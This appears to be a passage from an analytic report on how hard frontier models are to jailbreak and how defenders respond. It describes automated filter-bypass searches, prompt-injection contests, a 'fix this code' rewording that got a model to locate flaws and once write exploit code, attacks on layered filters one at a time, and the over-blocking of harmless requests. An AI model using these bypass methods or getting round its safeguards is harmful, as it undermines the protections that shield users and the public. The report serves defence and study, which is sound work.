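The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is about 40-fold, but it compares only two systems, and the two times measure different work. An expert found and applied an already public attack on the older system, while the experts testing the newer one had to invent an attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only minutes to copy it, at least until the developer blocked it. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

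According to Davies, public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict one another because they concern different kinds of request. A developer can truthfully report that a new model resists jailbreaks about biological weapons while people on social media post offensive text they got from it within minutes. Developers have put the most effort into preventing jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects, and the extra filters for those subjects may do nothing for other requests.

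Greater intelligence alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak. AISI used results from a public contest to compare models' resistance to attack with their scores on a difficult science exam. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Most of the improvement in resistance came from work on safeguards.

### An automated attack on the strongest filters

Finding a jailbreak need not take hours of human work once someone has automated the search. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports the results of a program that searches for universal jailbreaks and learns only whether a filter blocked each attempt. One of its targets was Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic puts around its models. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these filters and found only one fully successful attack.

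The program succeeded after about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. The researchers tested the resulting jailbreak on questions about biological misuse that the program had not used in its search. The jailbreak raised the average score of the answers from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic prompting strategies added. Against the filter that reads prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5, about 800,000 queries costing $210 produced an average score of 75.6%. These scores depend on whether an answer contains specific technical details, so they are not attack success rates. An average of 25.5% could come from a few complete answers or many partial ones.

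More attempts at each question helped here too. Taking the best of 50 answers raised the 25.5% to 39.9%, and the 75.6% to 94.3%.

Each query cost less than a tenth of a cent, so money was hardly an obstacle, but that figure excludes most of the effort. AISI's researchers spent months developing the program, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The accounts AISI used against OpenAI's filter were also exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who set off the filter so many times would probably have lost the account.

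The program attacks only the filter. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, and they describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the filter. This is a problem for the company that accepts certified code, because a contributor who runs an open model at home without the filter has to get past only the model's refusals. AISI notes that people can also remove the refusal training from an open model cheaply, though the company's fingerprint check would detect that change.

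### Why a fixed set of test prompts overstates safety

Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks the exact text of 1,000 known jailbreaks. The filter scores perfectly when tested on those 1,000, but an attacker can defeat it by changing a word. Real defences generalise better than this, but a fixed test set has the same basic fault. Its prompts were written to defeat older models, and developers have had time to train against them. A serious attacker would first try to write prompts that defeat the defence under test, and the fixed set contains none of these.

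Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences using attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the tuned attacks. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

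Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences against prompt injection, meant to keep the model following its user's request. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A jailbreak defence that its designers had tuned on earlier attacks failed 96% to 98% of the time.

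Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence separately, whereas large developers combine several. Their results therefore don't show that a commercial service with several safeguards would fail nine times in ten. They still show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a model is secure. FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from such a test, although FAR.AI made it harder to prepare for by adapting public techniques and combining them in new ways instead of copying known prompts.

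*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in Anthropic's models. The study used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from malware to insults and copyright. The first results, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. Five models from different developers judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four agreed.

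Six fixed disguises, each applied to every request, produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most 1% of the requests. A program that revised its prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded on 8.5%. On Fable 5, the fixed disguises succeeded on at most 0.2% of the requests and the adaptive program on 5.0%. The program could send more than six prompts per request, so some of its advantage may come from extra attempts.

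### How soon the first success comes

In a contest that Microsoft researchers helped to organise, 839 participants tried to trick a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which provides an unusually large record of people's failed attempts. A participant wrote an email for the assistant to read, and won a level if the assistant then sent a message its user had not asked for. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each email had passed, but could not see the assistant's reply. There was no penalty for failed attempts.

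Participants made 461,640 attempts, an average of 550 each, using 208,095 different emails. About 29,000 of those emails made the assistant perform the forbidden action. About 3,000 of these, or roughly one in 70 of all the different emails, also escaped detection. This rate combines results from beginners and experts on both easy and hard levels, so it is not the probability that any particular attacker will succeed on a given attempt.

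The type of defence had a large effect on how many attempts participants needed. A language model acting as a judge caught 99.4% of attacks, while filters that classify text caught only 60% to 68%, so the filters missed at least 50 times as many attacks as the judge. Yet participants needed only five to six times as many attempts to get past the judge, whereas they might have needed about 50 times as many if they had sent attacks at random. One likely reason is that they changed their emails after each failure, so the detection rate for an average attack is a poor guide to the detection rate for the attacks they eventually settled on.

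Some of the contest's attacks also worked on other models. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed less than 5% of the time on earlier tests but 32% of the time on attacks from the contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues later had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on the stronger GPT-5.2.

Most successes in Franco's study came early. The adaptive search could revise its prompts for up to three rounds, and about half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first. This fits the earlier evidence that some requests are much easier than others. Because the search stopped so soon, the study can't show how many of the requests that still failed would succeed after hundreds of attempts.

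Franco ran two of the attacks on all three models. One was the adaptive search, and the other was a single persuasive rewording that did not use the model's replies. The first row of the table gives the success rate for both attacks together. The last two rows count only attempts that received a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all attempts | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
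| Attempts that received any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success when the model replied, adaptive search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success when the model replied, single rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came almost entirely from giving no answer more often. Franco thinks this makes the difference in robustness smaller than it seems. But an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, so the first row is the better measure of protection. A model that gives no answer so often may also refuse legitimate users, which the study did not measure because it tested only harmful requests.

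The ranking partly depends on how many of the judges' five votes Franco required. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough and better when three or more were needed.

### Where the results conflict

Timm and colleagues also ran their attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak, whereas Franco counted 902 harmful answers from the same model in the two shared attacks alone. Much of this difference comes from how the studies defined success. FAR.AI's total excludes an attack that works on 20% of the requests in a domain, but that attack still gives someone with a single request a one-in-five chance of success. Franco's attacker could also write a different prompt for each request, while FAR.AI's had to find one reusable pattern.

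Which definition matters depends on the attacker. Someone developing a biological weapon would need answers to many questions, which a universal jailbreak would provide. The company's contributor needs only one malicious file. On Franco's cybersecurity requests, the adaptive search succeeded 11.4% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 0.6% with Fable 5. A contributor who can choose among several kinds of malicious code would have a fair chance of succeeding with Opus 4.8, even though that model passed FAR.AI's test.

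The reported costs also differ, but they cover different work and different targets. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would cost more than $14,000, while AISI paid about $330 to break Anthropic's filters. FAR.AI's estimate assumes an attacker who tries fixed combinations and learns nothing from the replies. AISI's figure covers only the final search by a program that took months to build, and the wages for that work would probably have exceeded $14,000. AISI also attacked the filters as they stood by February 2026, before Fable 5 existed, and Anthropic has since added measures against this attack.

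Differences in the service may also explain why Fable 5 did better in FAR.AI's test than in Franco's. FAR.AI tested it after it returned from its June withdrawal with a new filter (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Franco's first results came out before that, and Franco's study did not try to reproduce all the filters and monitoring of a commercial service.

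Franco concludes from the failure of fixed disguises that disguise alone no longer works against leading models, which goes further than the evidence. The conclusion may be true of the two Anthropic models in that part of the study. But all of FAR.AI's attacks were fixed, some included disguises, and hundreds worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining techniques probably helped those attacks, but the models clearly differ too.

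The studies agree more on which models are strongest than on how strong they are. Fable 5 came first or joint first in both FAR.AI's and Franco's comparisons. The security company F5's August 2026 ranking, in *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), also puts Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

### Whether the results apply to newer models

Developers have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and an older model's result is a poor guide to its successor's. Fable 5.1 failed three times as often as Fable 5 in Franco's test. The largest increase was for attacks that used a single rewording, which succeeded 33 times in 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. But Fable 5.1 did better on child safety, where the adaptive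 search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker can't explain that improvement.

Grok also improved in some areas and got worse in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. A developer can fix one weakness and introduce another in the same release, so each version needs its own test.

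A test of how hard it is to find a working prompt has to leave the model's safeguards on. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) to measure what the models could do. Both models broke into a simulated company network in which AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The test shows how much help an attacker could get from a successful jailbreak, but not how many attempts they would need to find one.

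## What can defenders do if one working prompt is enough?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time, because of a jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards, meant to keep that ability from ordinary users.

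Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 on code with known security flaws and on code in which they had planted new ones. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to read their report as an outside security expert, describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the fixes. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

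Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June. The next day, the officials pressed Anthropic to take the models down, without success. That evening, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

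Officials told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the jailbreak opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. When Anthropic later tested more models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write it.

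The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic named the models it compared, and Moussouris gives a similar account, whereas the claim about full cyber abilities comes from unnamed officials. About 100 security professionals signed a letter making the same point about other models, but most had not seen Amazon's report. But the comparison with weaker models does not show that Fable 5's safeguards worked, since they stopped the plain request but a simple rewording got past them.

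The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right, because the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Anthropic's warning that some routine coding and debugging would go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

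### What one prompt is enough for

One prompt is nearly always enough to get one bad answer. In its June statement, Anthropic describes every safeguard in the industry as vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour and little else. Fable 5's filters therefore also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin produces answers that would do little harm, and Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group.

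In July Anthropic published a list of what the filters should stop. They should block ransomware and other malicious software, and high-risk work that serves both attackers and defenders, such as writing exploits. They block a large share of lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can find. They should allow debugging and fixing known flaws. The prompt "Fix this code" is hard to place on this list because it can be a request to repair a known flaw or a way to discover an unknown one.

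A wide margin also blocks requests from honest users. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, do many of the blocked tasks every day. Anthropic intends to keep blocking these tasks until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.

A universal jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker than a narrow one, because it also works on the next request. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model, which says that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so its account is consistent with Anthropic's statement. But even if it covers only a few subjects, a jailbreak that works throughout a long task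 can do more damage than one that yields a single reply.

A jailbreak leads to real harm only if the model's answer is correct and gives the attacker something they could not easily get elsewhere, and someone then acts on it. Governments and developers mostly care about that harm, but a successful jailbreak is much easier to observe.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could discuss a new jailbreak in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

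| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, and the finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

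If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

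A jailbreak's severity level can change even if the model doesn't. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, a secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability until someone leaks it, and then it gets the maximum score.

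Measuring capability gain against other models is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw one product. But if a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model are rated less severe, even though attackers as a group are better off.

The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute either. The government and Anthropic disagreed about the capability gain, and the only way to resolve that is to run the same task on other models. CNAS wants US agencies to have a standing process for these tests. Its own criteria are similar to the scale's but also include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or an agent's long task.

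The scale measures capability gain, which is the wrong thing to measure for the company that accepts certified code. Suppose a contributor's jailbreak makes the approved model write an ordinary back door that any competent programmer could have written. The capability gain is practically zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. It still defeats the company's rule, which works only if the model never writes such a file.

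### Are jailbroken answers worse?

Defenders might hope that a jailbreak damages the answer. A model that has to decode a disguised question or play an elaborate role may make more mistakes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this as

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is one third. Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes rare expertise, so researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%, while others hardly reduced it. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now several generations old.

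Stronger models now lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, which the stronger models were better at decoding. AISI's automated attack, which leaves the question unchanged, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the filters on three Claude models.

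Performance fell more on tests that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on one that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The loss may be greater on long tasks because small increases in the error rate compound over many steps. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error falls from 61% to 22%.

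Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. The opposite result would have been more convenient for Anthropic. A company that accepts files from a contributor has even less reason to count on the loss, because the contributor can test each file at home and submit one that works.

### Do layers turn the odds around?

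The usual reply to "one prompt is enough" is defence in depth. If a service has several safeguards, a prompt has to get past all of them, while the defender needs only one to hold. Take three layers that each let 10% of attempts through. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. An attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with about 30 against one layer.

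The layers' mistakes are usually related. Developers may train two filters on the same examples of harmful text, so an unusual disguise may fool both filters and the model. Suppose each of the three layers lets through 10% of all attempts, and a few attempts exploit a weakness that all three share. Those few get past every layer, even if the layers judge the other attempts independently.

| Attempts that exploit a shared weakness | Attempts that pass all three layers | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
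|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | About 510 |
| 2% | 2.1% | About 145 |
| 5% | 5.0% | About 60 |
| 10% | 10% | About 30 |

If the three layers share a weakness that affects 2% of attempts, about twenty times as many attempts get through as simple multiplication would give. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because every layer has the same 10% failure rate in every row.

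Attackers can also work on one layer at a time if a service's refusals reveal which layer blocked the request. Similarly, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 30 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with one filter for prompts and another for answers. Ordinary attacks never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests, but attacking the layers in turn succeeded on 71% of them. An attack developed against different filters still succeeded on 33%. The filters were strict enough to block 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defender, but they were small open models, and large developers probably have better ones. The filters did help, since attacks succeeded more often on the same model without them.

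McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer stopped them. This makes things harder for honest users, because someone whose debugging request fails for no stated reason doesn't know whether to reword it or complain. With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to tell users when a filter blocks a request and to send the request to Opus 4.8.

Layers also mainly protect against the first success. A filter that gives the same text the same score will let a working prompt through every time, until someone changes the filter. The model's own answer may still vary, but a few retries usually take care of that. For an attacker who wants to make money, a jailbreak is worth finding if

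n × v > C

where C is the cost of finding it, n is the number of times it works before the defender stops it, and v is the value of each use. If it costs 20,000 dollars to find and each use is worth 50 dollars, it has to work more than 400 times. Layers raise C. A defender can also lower n by catching the attacker or fixing the weakness, or lower v by limiting what an output can do.

### Bans, and the people they catch by mistake

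Without monitoring, a failed attempt costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose that each attempt against the three independent layers succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance that an account succeeds before it loses access is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With b at 5%, that is about 2%, so the attacker needs around 50 accounts on average. With b at 50%, they need around 500. Both cases take about 1,000 attempts, but the attacker now has to keep opening accounts that the provider doesn't link to one another. Here the odds shift towards the defender, because the attacker has to avoid notice repeatedly.

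Detection also reduces the number of times a working jailbreak can succeed, even if the provider notices only afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic admits that this carries "real costs" with its customers. A law firm or a hospital may be unable to use a service that stores confidential text for a month.

Mistaken bans also matter. A service with ten million customers that wrongly bans one in 10,000 locks out 1,000 people. Many of them will be security researchers, whose ordinary requests look like attacks. A provider can reduce such mistakes by verifying people's identity and giving trusted professionals wider access, but this adds paperwork, reduces privacy, and excludes people without a recognised employer.

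### Finding and patching weaknesses first

A jailbreak stops working once defenders patch it. Fable 5 was offline for everyone during the 18 days that export controls were in place. Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

A patch that blocks 99% of attempts may still not stop a persistent attacker. If the other 1% gave useful answers and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average to succeed. Anthropic responds that the answers that get through are too vague to help. Patches can also block legitimate work, as Fable 5's did, and a new version may be easier to jailbreak overall, as Fable 5.1 was in Franco's tests.

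Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses instead of using or selling them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Such programmes produce realistic attacks, and some of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from an earlier one. But they work only if honest researchers are exempt from losing their accounts when they attack the system, and an attacker may try to use the same exemption.

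NIST combines these measures in the advice it published with Vassilev's proof. It recommends that defenders have their own testers attack the system constantly, keep updating the safeguards, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof is unsound, but the advice is still sound because it assumes only that some jailbreaks will get through, which is well supported. NIST also warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon try it on others. Developers therefore have a reason to share reports, although anyone who learns of an unpatched jailbreak could leak it.

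Making attacks too expensive, which is NIST's goal, works best against criminals who want a profit. Someone who wants to cause a single catastrophe may value one use of a jailbreak enough to pay almost any price for it, and patching the jailbreak after that use would be too late.

### Limiting what an output can do

A program can harm only what it can reach. A company can run new code in a sandbox, a closed environment without network access or passwords, and then release it to 1% of customers before the rest. If something goes wrong, the company can restore the previous version. Agents can likewise work on copies of files and ask permission before sending anything out.

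These limits don't depend on recognising the harmful prompt, so they also work against jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet. But they slow down legitimate work, and customers wait longer for improvements. A weather program, for example, needs network access, so somebody has to decide which addresses it may contact.

Limits of this kind don't protect against dangerous information, because a sandbox can't undo an explanation of how to make a poison once the model has given it. For such subjects, a provider has to keep the model from answering or make the later steps harder, for example by controlling the sale of ingredients.

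### Released weights and the weakest model

Most of these measures work only if the developer still runs the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a safer version but can't change the old copies, see what people ask them, or ban anyone from using them. People can also leave out the filters and train away the refusals, as *Jailbreak-Tuning* demonstrates, so a careful developer has to decide before release whether the model is safe without any safeguards. Keeping the weights private also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine them, and users depend on a provider that can cut them off, as happened to Fable 5's customers.

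Even if one model is perfectly protected, an attacker it refuses will probably try another, so overall security depends on the weakest model within reach, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between models, and an attacker who wants help with a common task would choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak.

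The argument has a limit, because the least protected model may not be capable of the attack. If only Mythos 5 can carry it out, poor safeguards on a small open model don't help the attacker, and good safeguards on Mythos 5 are worthwhile. That advantage lasts only until other models catch up, which Moussouris expected many open models to do within months. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard, made up of defences that some developers already use, that governments could require when they buy AI services. It would improve the weakest safeguards among new commercial models but would not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded.

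Stricter safeguards on the best models can also leave defenders worse off than attackers. In another post, Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while attackers carry on. She is right that attackers can use other models, but defenders can use most of them too, so their loss is whatever the best model can do that the others can't.

### What would help the company

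The company has an advantage over the public because its contributor can't switch to whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. The proof has to name a model on the approved list. When someone finds a serious jailbreak, the company can also remove that model from the list and stop accepting files from it, even though the old weights will still exist. If the company approves several models, though, a dishonest contributor will choose the one that is easiest to jailbreak, so a short list is safer.

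| Measure | What a dishonest contributor loses | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only output that the developer's own service has signed | The chance to practise at home without filters, monitoring or bans | Fees, stored data and blocked requests |
| Approve only a few models | The choice of an easy target | Some have to give up the model they prefer |
| Verify identities and exclude anyone who submits malicious code | The chance to start again under a new name | Paperwork, less privacy and some mistaken exclusions |
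| Run new files in a sandbox and release them gradually | Most of the harm from a file that gets through | Delays, and extra questions about code that needs access |
| Keep all proofs and pay for reports of working jailbreaks | Repeated use of the same jailbreak | Rechecks of work that the company had already accepted |

Requiring the developer's signature changes the contributor's odds the most, because the provider can then see every failed attempt. In return, the company has to trust the provider, and the signature has to cover the filters as well as the weights. The signature should also identify which model answered. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so an honest contributor may submit a file from a model that isn't on the company's list. Adding Opus 4.8 to the list would avoid this problem, but Franco's cybersecurity attacks succeeded far more often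 against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.

The company should pay for prompts that make an approved model write malicious code, but not for flaws people report in their own submissions. If it paid for every bug found in certified files, a contributor could plant bugs and then report them.

The sandbox is the most useful measure for ordinary files, because it works regardless of the model, the prompt or the contributor's intentions. A routine that sorts names doesn't need the network, so the sandbox can block access to it, and a hidden instruction to send the names to a stranger would fail. A login routine is harder to restrict because it has to handle passwords and decide whom to admit. A back door in one would use permissions that the company had to grant, so somebody still has to read the code in files like these.
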